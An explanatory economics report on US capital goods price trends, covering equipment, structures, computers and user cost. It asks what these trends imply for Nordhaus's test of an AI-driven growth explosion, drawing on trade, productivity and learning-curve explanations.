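# Capital Goods Prices and the Prospect of an AI-Driven Growth Explosion

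## Capital goods, their prices and the idea of a growth explosion

Capital goods are produced goods, such as machines, buildings and software, that people use for years to make other things. Their prices help determine how fast an economy can grow, and for about a decade they have also figured in arguments about artificial intelligence. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015) asked whether rapid progress in computing and AI would soon bring the economy to a Singularity, a point after which growth would accelerate sharply. He built a growth model that includes such a point and derived several signs that should appear in American data as the economy approaches it. One sign is that the prices of capital goods should fall at an ever faster rate, until capital as a whole is getting cheaper about as fast as information technology. Nordhaus found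 neither this sign nor most of the others, and he concluded that the Singularity was not near.

The paper appeared in a journal in 2021, and AI forecasters have debated whether its tests are a good guide to timing. They have reduced the price test to the claim that capital should get very cheap as a Singularity approaches, and that outside computers it is getting cheaper only slowly. The record broadly supports the second part of this claim. Computers have become about 3,000 times cheaper relative to consumption since 1970, while structures have become more expensive, according to official figures that Gourio and Rognlie (2020) discuss in *Capital Heterogeneity and Investment Prices*. The first part is theoretical and much less certain, because whether it holds depends on what "cheap" means and how readily machines can replace people.

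### What counts as a capital good

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the national accounts, and most of the price series in this debate follow its definitions. BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), a chapter of its handbook, defines fixed assets (the accountants' term for capital goods) as produced assets that are used repeatedly or continuously in production for more than a year. The word "produced" excludes land, so the accounts count the value of a new house but not of the plot beneath it. The one-year rule excludes flour, fuel and other materials that production uses up.

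BEA sorts capital goods into three classes. *Structures* are houses, offices, factories, pipelines, railway tracks, power plants, dams, mines and wells. *Equipment* covers machinery, vehicles, furniture and computers. *Intellectual property products* are software, research and development, and artistic originals such as films and books that firms copy and sell. The third class has grown through investment and also because BEA expanded what it counts as capital goods, adding software in 1999 and research and artistic originals in 2013.

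Some of the classifications are surprising. A lift counts as part of the building around it. A chip that a firm buys to repair a server is a running expense, although the server is capital. A home is capital even when its owner lives in it, because the accounts treat the owner as a business renting the home to itself, but a family's car is consumption. Mineral exploration is classed under structures for practical reasons, although its output could belong with intellectual property, according to BEA's glossary entry *Intellectual property products*. A data centre falls into all three classes. The building and its built-in electrical and cooling systems are structures, the servers are equipment, and the programs that run on them are intellectual property.

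Non-computer capital is everything in the three classes except computers. It still includes software and communication equipment, which are also information technology. A price index that also excludes these will fall more slowly than one that includes them.

### Cheaper than what?

A machine's price means little by itself because inflation raises prices generally. If a lathe costs $100,000 in one year and $120,000 ten years later, and other prices have risen by half in the meantime, the lathe has become a fifth cheaper relative to other goods. Economists therefore divide the price of capital goods by another price, usually that of consumption, output or labor, and each ratio measures something different.

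Dividing the price of a capital good by the price of consumption gives the amount of consumption people give up for each unit they invest in. In Gourio and Rognlie's model, p units of the consumption good can be turned into one unit of a given kind of capital. When p falls, a household that gives up the same amount of consumption gets more machinery. Economists call the progress that lowers p investment-specific technical change. On a steady growth path, the quantity of each kind of capital grows at the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of that capital's price. If output grows at 2% a year and the price of a machine falls at 3%, the stock of that machine grows at 5%.

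Dividing the price of capital goods by the price of *output* shows how fast an economy can accumulate capital out of what it makes. A country that produces $1,000 of goods a year and invests $200 of it can add 20 machines at $10 each, or 40 at $5 each, without saving more. Unlike consumption, output includes the capital goods themselves, so a fall in their price also lowers the price of output. If they make up a fifth of output and their price falls by 5% while consumption prices stay the same, the price of output falls by about 1%. Capital then becomes roughly 4% cheaper relative to output, compared with 5% relative to consumption. This gap hardly matters for small price changes, but it widens as capital goods become a larger share of output.

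Dividing by *wages* expresses the price of a machine in hours of work, which is how an employer would compare it with the cost of a worker. This ratio can fall a lot even without any progress in making machines. If the price of a machine keeps pace with consumer prices while wages rise 2% a year faster, the machine costs half as many hours of work after 35 years. So when the price of capital falls relative to wages, part of the fall is just wage growth. This matters for interpreting Nordhaus's result, because he stated his prediction relative to output but measured it relative to wages.

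### The cost of using a machine

A firm that hires a worker buys hours of work, and with capital too, what enters production is the service of the machine over some period. The price of that service is the user cost. The OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for statisticians from the intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, derives it from a simple question: what is the lowest rent at which the owner would let the machine for a year? The rent has to cover the interest on the money tied up in the machine. It also has to cover the value that the machine loses through ageing, and any further loss because new machines of the same type have become cheaper in the meantime. In symbols:

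R = p(r + d − g_p)

Here R is the annual user cost, p the purchase price, r the interest rate, d the depreciation rate and g_p the growth rate of p. When the price is falling, g_p is negative, which raises the user cost. The interest rate and the price growth rate must be either both nominal or both adjusted for inflation.

An example with invented numbers shows how far purchase price and user cost can diverge. A firm can buy an established machine for $100,000 or a newer one, which does the same work, for $80,000. Both lose 10% of their value a year through ageing.

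| Machine and conditions | Purchase price | Interest | Depreciation | Price change per year | User cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established machine | $100,000 | 5% | 10% | 0% | $15,000 |
| Newer machine, same conditions | $80,000 | 5% | 10% | 0% | $12,000 |
| Newer machine, price falling fast | $80,000 | 5% | 10% | −15% | $24,000 |
| Newer machine, high interest | $80,000 | 15% | 10% | 0% | $20,000 |

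In the third row, the newer machine costs a fifth less to buy but 60% more to use. Next year competitors will be able to buy the same machine for $68,000, and a sensible rent has to compensate the owner for that drop in value. People who own computers ordinarily face this kind of loss.

The formula uses the price change that owners *expect*, which nobody can observe directly. The OECD manual therefore allows statisticians to drop the last term when an asset's price moves roughly in line with general prices, but warns that this can introduce a bias when relative prices show marked trends. The shortcut may do little harm for most machinery, but it leaves out much of the cost of owning computers.

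A growth explosion would probably raise interest rates. Gourio and Rognlie's model uses a standard condition, r = ρ + σg, in which r is the interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ is people's impatience and σ measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. People who expect to be far richer next year need a high return before they will save today. With ρ at 2% and σ at 1, consumption growth of 2% implies an interest rate of 4%, and growth of 20% implies 22%. At a steady purchase price, the user cost of the $80,000 machine would rise from $11,200 a year to $25,600. Its purchase price would have to drop to $35,000 to bring the user cost back to $11,200. This need not stop investment, since machines in such an economy would have to earn enough to pay those interest rates. But purchase prices alone are a poor guide to how expensive capital is when growth is very fast.

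### Efficiency units, the capital share and substitution

Prices also depend on what counts as one machine. If this year's robot costs $50,000, the same as last year's, but does twice the work, the price of a robot is unchanged while the price of robot work has halved. Efficiency units measure capital by what it can do, so the new robot counts as two units at $25,000 each. The 3,000-fold fall in computer prices is adjusted for quality in this way. The choice of unit also affects quantities. If a firm keeps spending the same amount on robots, its accounts will show no change while its capital in efficiency units doubles.

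The capital share is the part of income that goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers. If a bakery earns $100,000 a year after paying for flour and power, and pays $60,000 of that to the bakers and $40,000 to the owner of the ovens, its capital share is 40%.

If the user cost of ovens halves relative to the bakers' wages, the effect on the capital share depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly the mix of inputs responds to a change in their relative price. With an elasticity of one, the bakery doubles its ovens per baker, which offsets the halved price and keeps the capital share at 40%. With an elasticity of two, it uses four times as many ovens per baker, so payments to capital double relative to wages and the share rises to 57%. With an elasticity of one half, it adds only about 41% more ovens per baker, because an oven without someone to tend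 it bakes little, and the share falls to 32%. Inputs are called gross substitutes when their elasticity is above one and gross complements when it is below one.

The bakery's arithmetic also determines whether cheap capital can speed up a whole economy's growth without limit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI scenarios, gives the standard result for models with a constant elasticity of substitution. If capital and labour are gross complements, accumulating capital cannot sustain long-run growth without progress that makes labour itself more productive. If they are gross substitutes, capital accumulation alone can sustain growth, although the elasticity may have to exceed some threshold above one. This does not require perfect substitution, in which machines could replace workers in every task. Nordhaus also treats substitutability as the key question, in his case between information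 and conventional inputs. A fall in computer prices that would transform an economy where inputs are substitutes could have little effect on growth where they are complements.

### What a growth explosion is

A growth explosion is a large and sustained acceleration of economic growth. Economists use different thresholds. Nordhaus dates his Singularity from when growth passes 20% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, cites researcher Tom Davidson's 2021 definition, which requires gross world product to grow by more than 30% a year.

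*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several scenarios with a historical growth trend of 2.07% a year. In one, from work by the economists Korinek and Suh, full automation takes 20 years and growth rises to 18%. In another, based on the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, growth reaches 30% as early as 2028. An economy doubles in about 34 years on the historical trend, in a little over four years at 18% growth, and in under three at 30%. If AI instead raised output by 7% over a decade and growth then returned to its old rate, people would be richer, but this would not be a growth explosion.

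Growth models allow more extreme paths. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review these models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, and an earlier version of their review distinguishes three kinds of acceleration. In the first, growth steps up to a permanently higher rate, as it did with the Industrial Revolution. In the second, a Type I explosion, the growth rate keeps rising without bound. In the third, a Type II explosion, it rises so fast that output becomes infinite at a finite date, which no real economy could achieve. The first kind is enough for the question about prices, since even a permanent step from 2% to 20% growth would be unprecedented.

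Cheap capital could be related to a growth explosion in three ways. It may be a *precondition*, so that growth cannot take off until capital goods in general have become far cheaper. Nordhaus's test assumes something close to this, and if it is right, slowly falling prices outside computers are evidence that no explosion is close. Cheap capital may instead be an *accelerator* of growth that has some other source, such as the automation of work. Prices would then be evidence about how fast an explosion could go, much more than about whether one could begin. Or cheap capital may be a *consequence*. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation of production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would raise growth dramatically. Machines that need no paid labour to build could become cheap only after that point, so we would expect decades of slow price decline beforehand. Different relationships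 can also hold for different goods. Computing might have to become very cheap before machines can take over most work, while factories, vehicles and buildings might become cheap only afterwards.

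## What the price record shows

Between 1970 and 2017, the price of new capital goods in the United States fell by about 1% a year relative to the price of consumption. Computers, communication equipment and software account for all of that decline. Gourio and Rognlie divide private capital into 57 categories, from computers to churches, and compare the price of each with the price of consumer services and non-durable goods such as food and fuel. In most categories, this relative price changed little.

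A category's contribution to the average price decline depends on how fast its price falls and its share of spending. Computer prices fell 3,000-fold over 47 years, or roughly 16% a year, and computers made up 3.5% of investment spending on average. Multiplying the two gives a little under 0.6 percentage points a year. Gourio and Rognlie's figure is 0.59 points, out of a total decline of 1.04% a year. Communication equipment contributed another 0.26 points and software 0.24. The three total 1.09 points, slightly more than the whole decline, so the other 87% of investment spending went on goods that on average became no cheaper.

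That average is flat because structures became more expensive while most non-computer machinery became slightly cheaper. The price of equipment other than computers and communication equipment fell by roughly 0.7% a year, or about 30% over 47 years (own calculation from Gourio and Rognlie's figures). The claim that non-computer capital is slowly getting cheaper is therefore about right for equipment but wrong when structures are included.

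Their figures for the main classes, averaged over 1970–2017, are as follows. Price changes are relative to consumption.

| Class | Share of investment | Share of capital stock | Depreciation per year | Price change per year, weighted by investment | Price change per year, weighted by stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 38% | 18% | 13.4% | −2.81% | −1.55% |
| Non-residential structures | 19% | 32% | 2.9% | +1.03% | +0.76% |
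| Residential structures | 25% | 46% | 2.2% | +0.59% | +0.63% |
| Intellectual property | 17% | 5% | 22.2% | −1.72% | −0.92% |
| All private capital | 100% | 100% | 5.4% | −1.04% | +0.20% |

In the last row, capital as a whole became cheaper by one measure and slightly more expensive by the other, even though both use the same underlying prices.

### Three ways to average the same prices

An index of capital prices is an average that depends on the weight given to each good. BEA's usual investment index weights each good by spending on new units that year. BEA also publishes an index that weights each good by the value of all units in use. Gourio and Rognlie add one that weights each good by its rental cost, meaning the user cost of all units in use.

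The choice matters because the goods with fast-falling prices also wear out or become obsolete quickly. Computers lose about 31% of their value a year, so firms replace them often. This makes them a large share of annual investment, even though they are only about 0.5% of the capital stock. Houses last for generations, so they make up nearly half of the stock but a much smaller share of annual investment.

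A hypothetical economy with two capital goods shows the effect. It has $100 million of computers, which lose 23% of their value a year through ageing and whose price falls 15% a year. It also has $1,900 million of buildings, which lose 3% a year through ageing and whose price rises 1% a year. Output grows 2% a year, and the interest rate is 6%.

On a steady growth path, the number of computers grows by 17% a year, which is output growth of 2% plus the 15% fall in price. Firms must also replace the 23% that wear out each year, so they spend 40% of the value of their computers on new ones, or $40 million. The quantity of buildings needs to grow by only 1% a year, and firms must replace another 3%, so they spend 4% of $1,900 million, or $76 million.

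The user cost formula gives a rental cost of 44% of the value of computers (6% + 23% + 15%) and 8% of the value of buildings (6% + 3% − 1%).

| Weights | Computers | Buildings | Computers' share | Price index, change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital stock | $100m | $1,900m | 5% | +0.2% |
| Investment | $40m | $76m | 34% | −4.5% |
| Rental cost | $44m | $152m | 22% | −2.6% |

The rows use the same prices, but computers have almost seven times as much weight in the investment index as in the stock index. That difference is enough to make the investment index fall rapidly while the stock index rises slightly.

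The rental index always lies between the other two on a steady growth path, provided that the interest rate exceeds the growth rate. The rental cost of a good then equals investment in it plus the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate, multiplied by the value of the stock. In the example the gap is 4%, so the rental cost of the buildings is $76 million plus 4% of $1,900 million, which is $152 million. Gourio and Rognlie use this relationship to avoid having to observe rents, which few owners of capital ever charge. The rental index becomes

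g_R = s × g_I + (1 − s) × g_K

where g_I and g_K are the yearly changes in the investment and stock indexes, and s is investment divided by the income of capital. In the American data s is about 0.51. The result for 1970–2017 is therefore 0.51 × (−1.02%) + 0.49 × 0.23%, or −0.41% a year. (The inputs differ slightly from the class table because Gourio and Rognlie calculated them separately.)

| Period | Investment weights | Stock weights | Rental weights |
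|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1984 | −0.23% | +0.65% | +0.16% |
| 1985–2005 | −1.49% | +0.09% | −0.73% |
| 2006–2017 | −1.12% | −0.01% | −0.51% |
| 1970–2017 | −1.02% | +0.23% | −0.41% |

Steady growth is a strong assumption for half a century of data. As a check, Gourio and Rognlie compared their index for non-residential capital with one from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which estimates rental costs industry by industry. The two indexes follow similar trends, but the Bureau's fluctuates more.

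An index with investment weights measures the cost of this year's purchases, and one with stock weights measures the cost of rebuilding everything the country already has. An index with rental weights measures the cost of buying capital that yields the same services. In Gourio and Rognlie's model, rental weights are the right ones for long-run growth. They are also the right ones for the labour share. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour were 1.25, price changes since 1970 should have cut labour's share of income by 9 percentage points according to the investment index, but by only 3 according to the rental index.

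The claim that American capital has been getting 1% cheaper a year uses the measure that falls fastest of the three. The rental index fell less than half as much, by about 18% over 47 years (own calculation). It is still an index of purchase prices, so it leaves out changes in interest rates.

### The record to 2025

Annual indexes from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) extend the record by eight years. Equipment prices come from *Gross Private Domestic Investment* (2026), and computer prices from its companion table for computers and peripheral equipment (2026). *Private fixed investment in equipment and software* (2026) covers what BEA calls "other equipment": furniture, some electrical goods, and machinery for farms, building sites, mines, oilfields and service businesses. The table below divides each index by consumer prices from *Personal consumption expenditures (implicit price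 deflator)* (2026). The results are this report's own calculations.

| Period | All equipment | Computers | Other equipment | All equipment at end of period (1970 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | −0.8% | −23.3% | +1.2% | 92 |
| 1980–1990 | −2.4% | −16.1% | −0.2% | 72 |
| 1990–2000 | −3.7% | −19.4% | −0.4% | 49 |
| 2000–2010 | −3.4% | −12.0% | +0.1% | 35 |
| 2010–2020 | −1.7% | −2.6% | −0.3% | 29 |
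| 2020–2025 | −0.8% | −2.3% | +0.9% | 28 |

These falls are slightly slower than those Gourio and Rognlie found. Equipment prices fell by 2.5% a year from 1970 to 2017 on this measure, compared with 2.8% on theirs. The main reason is probably that the consumer price index used here includes durable goods such as televisions, many of which have also become cheaper.

Equipment cost 28% as much relative to consumption in 2025 as in 1970, but most of the fall took place between 1980 and 2010. In the 1990s and 2000s equipment was getting cheaper even in plain dollars, and BEA's index was 30% lower in 2020 than in 1991. Then it turned. Equipment prices rose by 6% in 2022, the largest increase since 1981, and between 2021 and 2025 they rose almost exactly as much as consumer prices. (The quarterly movements during the AI investment boom come up later.)

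Computer prices followed the same course, but more extremely. Relative to consumption, computers were already 2,500 times cheaper in 2010 than in 1970, and by 2025 they were about 3,700 times cheaper. In plain dollars, BEA's computer index was about 1% *higher* in 2025 than in 2012. Nordhaus was looking for price declines that speed up, but in the official figures, the price decline has nearly stopped for computers, the one capital good that had been getting cheaper at a spectacular rate.

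The "other equipment" column shows no meaningful trend. Tractors, excavators, drilling rigs and office furniture together cost about 10% more relative to consumption in 2025 than in 1970, and nearly half of that increase came after 2020. This group excludes factory machinery and vehicles, so it doesn't represent all non-computer equipment, but it covers much of the machinery for digging, building and farming.

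The longest comparison for business structures (buildings and other works) comes from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real private fixed investment* (2026). Their price relative to consumption almost tripled between 1929 and 2025. In 1929 it was 37% of its 2017 level (own calculation), and the Bureau's latest figures put it 12% above the 2017 level in 2023 and 7% above it in 2025.

Choi and Lee (2026), in *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, give prices for individual goods in 2020, divided by the price of output rather than the price of consumption. Each share in this selection is a percentage of spending within the good's class; for example, computers made up 10.9% of equipment investment.

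| Capital good | Share of class investment, 2020 | Price relative to output, 2020 (1970 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **All equipment** | 100% | 0.30 |
| Computers | 10.9% | below 0.01 |
| Communication equipment | 11.0% | 0.06 |
| Medical equipment | 9.6% | 0.43 |
| Light trucks | 9.5% | 0.76 |
| General industrial machinery | 8.3% | 1.06 |
| Special industry machinery | 3.8% | 1.22 |
| **All structures** | 100% | 1.81 |
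| Electric power structures | 5.7% | 1.72 |
| Factories | 5.0% | 1.74 |
| Warehouses | 2.9% | 1.87 |
| Offices | 6.2% | 1.91 |
| Oil and gas structures | 4.0% | 4.40 |

Over the fifty years after 1970, industrial machinery became slightly more expensive relative to output, and factories and power stations became more than 70% more expensive. Building many more machines would require all of these, but a price index driven mostly by computer prices is a poor guide to what they cost.

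Choi and Lee find that almost all kinds of structure have become more expensive since 1990, so housing alone can't explain the trend. It also extends beyond the United States. Using price data for 120 countries, they compared those that were rich in 1970 with those that were poor. Equipment prices fell faster in the typical rich country than in the typical poor one. Structure prices rose in the typical rich country but stayed roughly flat in poor countries. The increase in the United States was steep even for a rich country. The next section covers the causes, which include weak productivity in construction.

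### How much the indexes may be missing

All these figures depend on how well statisticians separate changes in price from changes in quality. If a new model costs 10% more and does 10% more work, the price per efficiency unit is unchanged, but statisticians who miss the improvement will record a 10% price rise. These errors accumulate, so an upward bias of one percentage point a year would overstate a good's price by about 60% after 50 years.

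Price indexes for buildings may overstate price increases because they miss improvements in insulation, wiring or finishes. Choi and Lee cite a 2025 estimate by the economists Garcia and Molloy that puts this bias in construction prices at between nearly zero and about 0.5 percentage points a year. The upper figure depends on generous assumptions about how much quality goes unmeasured. Even subtracting half a point a year would leave a rise of about 41% in the relative price of structures between 1970 and 2020, down from 81% (own calculation). The same adjustment would nearly eliminate the smaller increase that Gourio and Rognlie find for housing, 0.59% a year. They add that it is hard to separate the value of a building from the value of its land.

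The sudden levelling-off of computer prices is harder to interpret. Computers may have stopped improving so quickly for the money, or the index may have begun to miss more of the improvement. BEA's series alone can't show which happened, but a calculation can show how much the answer matters. Computers made up about 11% of equipment spending in 2020. If their prices had kept falling by 12% a year after 2010, as they did in the previous decade, instead of by 2.6%, equipment prices as a whole would have fallen by about 2.7% a year in the 2010s instead of 1.7% (own calculation).

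That correction is substantial and would remove much of the apparent slowdown in equipment prices, but it would not bring back the rate of the 1990s. It also would not change the measured price of a lathe, a truck or a warehouse, so the dispute over computer prices hardly matters for the claim about *non-computer* capital.

Ordinary machinery has its own measurement problem, mainly before 1983. In official figures, the price of equipment relative to consumption barely fell in the early postwar period and was only 13% lower in 1983 than in 1948 (own calculation from BEA's indexes). In 1990 the economist Robert Gordon published alternative prices that accounted more fully for improvements in quality, and these fell faster. Later economists extended his adjustments to more recent years.

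Gourio and Rognlie accept that the official figures of Gordon's time probably understated progress, but they use BEA's prices anyway. BEA has since improved its methods considerably, and they doubt that its errors are now worse for capital goods than for consumer goods, whose quality also improves. If the indexes miss equal amounts of improvement in tractors and restaurant meals, their relative price is still correct. There is also no ready alternative to BEA's prices for software, research and artistic originals.

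### Different industries, different capital

Caunedo and Keller (2023), in *Capital Embodied Structural Change*, use Gordon's prices up to 1983 and extend them with BEA's. They did not extrapolate his adjustments statistically beyond that year, because the relationship between his prices and the official ones might not hold for another thirty years. Their data cover 24 kinds of equipment, including software but not structures.

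The paper then measures how fast capital became cheaper for each sector of the economy. It averages the price changes of the 24 goods, weighting each good by its share of the sector's spending. Every sector pays the same price for a given machine, so any difference between sectors comes from what they buy.

Between 1948 and 2020, the price of new equipment relative to consumption fell by 1.5% a year in agriculture. It fell faster in manufacturing and fastest in services, but the paper gives two sets of figures for these sectors. The annual declines in manufacturing and services are 2.4% and 4.8% in its introduction, and 3.2% and 4.3% in its detailed results. Over the 72 years, the relative price of equipment fell to about a third of its initial level in agriculture and to 3–4% in services (own calculation).

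BEA's index for all equipment fell by only 1.7% a year relative to consumption prices over the same period (own calculation), which is close to the agricultural figure and well below the other two. Gordon's quality adjustments can explain only part of the difference. Caunedo and Keller find that quality-adjusted and official prices differ fairly little overall, and mostly in the early years and in agriculture. BEA also already adjusts the prices of computers and communication equipment, where quality changes fastest. Some of the remaining difference probably arises because Caunedo and Keller include software and leave out construction, property and government. The ranking of their three figures therefore deserves more confidence than the levels.

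Service firms bought more computing equipment than farmers did, and over time they also shifted their spending towards goods whose prices were falling quickly. When Caunedo and Keller hold each sector's purchases at their initial proportions, prices decline more slowly. A bank could do more of its work on computers as they became cheaper, but a farm could do so only to a limited extent because it still needed tractors. In agriculture, even Gordon's faster-falling prices give a decline of just 1.5% a year.

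## Why machines get cheaper slowly and buildings do not

A machine's price depends on what its maker pays for labour, materials and capital, how much output the maker gets from them, and the markup, which is the margin the seller adds to cost. Much of this cancels out when we compare two goods, because toolmakers, builders and restaurants hire from the same labour market and borrow at similar interest rates. What remains is mainly productivity. A good's relative price falls about as fast as productivity in making it outpaces productivity elsewhere:

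change in relative price = productivity growth elsewhere − productivity growth in making the good + extra growth in its input costs + extra growth in its markup

If productivity grows by 3% a year in lathe manufacturing and by 1% in consumer goods, lathes get about 2% cheaper each year relative to consumer goods. *The Price of Capital Goods*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study by Lian, Novta and colleagues (2019), traces the basic version of this rule to a 2007 model by the economists Hsieh and Klenow. That version leaves out the last two terms because in the model all industries have the same markups, pay the same prices for inputs and use them in the same proportions.

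Relative prices change only when productivity grows faster in some industries than in others. Suppose AI doubled productivity in every industry at once, and wages doubled too. A lathe would take half as many hours of work to buy, but it would still be worth the same number of restaurant meals. Rapid progress across the whole economy could therefore leave the price of capital relative to consumption unchanged.

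The rule also limits what progress in a single input can do. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 to make: $15,000 for design, $30,000 for factory labour, $45,000 for materials and bought-in parts, and $10,000 for the factory itself. Suppose also that AI halves the design cost every year while the other costs stay the same.

| Year | Design | Labour, materials and factory | Cost of machine | Fall during the year |
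|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $15,000 | $85,000 | $100,000 | |
| 1 | $7,500 | $85,000 | $92,500 | 7.5% |
| 2 | $3,750 | $85,000 | $88,750 | 4.1% |
| 3 | $1,875 | $85,000 | $86,875 | 2.1% |
| 4 | $938 | $85,000 | $85,938 | 1.1% |
| Design free | $0 | $85,000 | $85,000 | |

The cost of design falls by 50% a year, but the machine's price falls more and more slowly because design makes up a shrinking share of its cost. Even if design became free, the price would fall by only 15% in total.

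The example is too pessimistic in one respect. If design were free, the maker would use far more of it to look for a version of the machine that needs less steel or fewer hours of assembly. Cheap design can therefore lower costs by much more than design's share of them, depending on how easily engineers can improve the product.

### Productivity, trade and the price of machinery

Differences between countries illustrate the rule. Lian and colleagues report that in 2011 a given basket of machinery cost only about 8% more in the typical low-income country than in the typical advanced economy, but 2.7 times as much relative to local consumption prices. Machines sell for similar prices around the world, but workers in poor countries produce few goods that can be traded for them, and local services are cheap. Relative productivity and trade costs together explain up to 60% of the variation between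 countries.

Machinery has become cheaper almost everywhere. Between the early 1990s and 2014, its price relative to consumption fell by about 60% in advanced economies and 40% in emerging and developing ones, according to the version of Lian and colleagues' study in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. These figures include computers, which became about 90% cheaper.

To find out why, the economists used data on 33 industries in 40 countries from 1995 to 2011. They first estimated how an industry's prices respond to its labour productivity and to competition from imports, measured as imports divided by the industry's own value added. High domestic prices also attract imports, so to isolate the effect of imports on prices, they used only the changes in imports that tariff changes could explain. They then estimated how much imports raise productivity, because foreign competition can force domestic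 firms to become more efficient and cheaper foreign parts can help them do so. Finally, they applied both estimates to the period from 2000 to 2011.

In industries that make capital goods, a 1% rise in the import ratio directly lowered prices by about 0.5%. It also raised labour productivity by about 2.8%, and each 1% rise in productivity lowered prices by about 0.3%. Together, the two effects lowered prices by roughly 1.4% (own calculation). From their estimates, Lian and colleagues attribute more than two-thirds of the decline in capital goods prices from 2000 to 2011 to trade, and much of the rest to productivity gains unrelated to trade. In a summary for VoxEU, they put trade's share at "more than half".

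Trade clearly mattered, but its exact share is uncertain. Most of the estimated effect runs through productivity, and that part of the estimate depends heavily on the use of tariffs to measure the effect of imports. In a simple regression, a 1% rise in imports is associated with only 0.1% higher productivity in capital goods industries, and the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The economists argue that productive industries import less, which hides the benefit of imports in a simple comparison. But governments may have cut tariffs most in industries that were already improving. The economists acknowledge that their method would then exaggerate the role of trade.

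The period was also unusual because production was moving to China, whose share of world capital goods exports rose from 1–2% in the 1990s to 18% in 2017. Moving production to a cheaper country lowers prices while the move is under way, but after that, further declines need another cause. The timing of the slowdown fits this explanation. In ten advanced economies, machinery prices have fallen more slowly since the 2008 financial crisis, when trade growth also slowed.

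American trade policy has since become an obstacle. In September 2025 the Trump administration opened an investigation into imports of robots and industrial machinery, including computer-controlled machining centres, presses and industrial furnaces. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特朗普认定进口威胁国家安全，却暂缓加税，为制造业成本留出缓冲* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down Trump's earlier tariffs in 2026, and the administration is using investigations like this one to rebuild them. In October 2026 the White House declared the imports a threat to national security but set no new tariffs, allowing until late April 2027 for talks with trading partners. A month later, according to IndustryWeek's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026), the government proposed new duties on major partners, including China and the European Union.

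The effect of all this on equipment prices is hard to see so far. American equipment stopped getting cheaper relative to consumption around 2021, well before these tariffs. New duties could still raise prices noticeably. *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (Sun, 2026) finds that the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it bought in 2025, including most of the precise ones. A 10% tariff on these imports would raise the average price of machine tools by about 5% if buyers bore the full cost and domestic makers did not raise their own prices (own calculation). That would undo several years of ordinary price decline, but it would happen only once, like the gains from trade.

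### Learning curves and interdependent parts

Trade and productivity explain when machinery became cheaper, but not why some machines improve so much faster than others. Engineers have long described improvement with learning curves, which the engineer Wright applied to aircraft production in 1936. On such a curve, cost falls by a fixed fraction each time cumulative output (everything produced so far) doubles. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, write this as

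c ∝ y^(−α)

where c is the cost of a unit, y is cumulative output and α measures how fast cost falls. A typical α is 0.32, which means that cost falls by 20% with each doubling: the 200th unit costs 80% as much as the 100th. At that rate, halving the cost takes about nine times the cumulative output, and cutting it by 90% takes almost 1,300 times (own calculation).

Two products with the same learning curve can get cheaper at very different speeds. If a new product's cumulative output grows by 40% a year, it doubles every two years, and on the typical curve the price falls by about 10% a year. If a mature product's cumulative output grows by 3% a year, doubling takes 23 years and the price falls by only about 1% a year. The world has already built so many lathes, trucks and pumps that another year's production adds little experience.

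If learning curves are causal, growth itself partly explains why capital gets cheaper. At the typical rate, for example, a tenfold increase in the cumulative output of robots would roughly halve their cost. But causation also runs the other way, because cheaper products sell more. McNerney and colleagues also note that other researchers have fitted cost data with curves based on time or the current rate of production instead. A forecaster who relies on a learning curve may therefore overestimate how much a sudden boom in production would reduce costs.

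McNerney and colleagues attribute the differences in α to how much a product's parts depend on one another. In their model, a technology has many components, and changing one affects the costs of d components, including the one changed. An engineer picks a component at random and changes it, which gives all d affected components new random costs, and keeps the change only if their total cost falls. For example, a lighter piston may need a different crankshaft, new bearings and better cooling, and is worth adopting only if the whole set becomes cheaper.

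Improvements become harder to find as costs fall. With a single independent component, halving its cost also halves the chance that the next random attempt will beat it. With three linked components the chance falls to an eighth, because all three new costs have to be low together, and with ten it falls to about a thousandth. The result is a learning curve with

α = 1/(γd)

where γ measures how hard it is to improve an individual component. The total number of components does not affect the long-run rate. A product with thousands of independent parts can improve quickly, while one with a few dozen tightly linked parts improves slowly.

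The model counts *attempts* at improvement and reproduces the usual learning curve if attempts rise in proportion to output. AI could make attempts rise faster than output by trying many more designs for each machine a factory builds. The table shows the effect in the model when γ is 1 (own calculation from the formula).

| Components that each change affects (d) | Cost after twice as many attempts | Cost after 1,000 times as many attempts |
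|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 79% | 10% |
| 5 | 87% | 25% |
| 10 | 93% | 50% |

A thousandfold increase in design work would greatly reduce the cost of a product with independent parts but only halve the cost of one with ten linked parts. These figures are illustrative. Real engineers don't search at random, and a good AI designer might find better changes or rearrange the product so that fewer parts depend on one another. But the model also lets costs fall towards zero, whereas the metal in a real machine always costs something.

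Transistors come close to the favourable case. A transistor is a tiny pattern on silicon, and a manufacturer that halves its width and length can fit four in the space of one. The same change improves billions of identical devices, each of which uses less material. Solar panels also consist of many identical cells, and makers can use thinner silicon or less silver without redesigning a complicated mechanism.

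An engine has to withstand heat and large forces, so a change to one moving part often requires changes to its neighbours. A machine tool has to hold a cutter steady to within a few hundredths of a millimetre or less. A lighter frame would save steel but vibrate more, so the maker would have to compensate elsewhere. Shrinking the machine doesn't help either, because a press for car doors has to be larger than a car door.

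Computers became vastly cheaper after 1970, while general industrial machinery did not. This fits the contrast but does not prove the theory, because chips also had fast-growing sales and enormous research budgets, and how strongly a product's parts depend on one another is much harder to observe than how fast the product improves.

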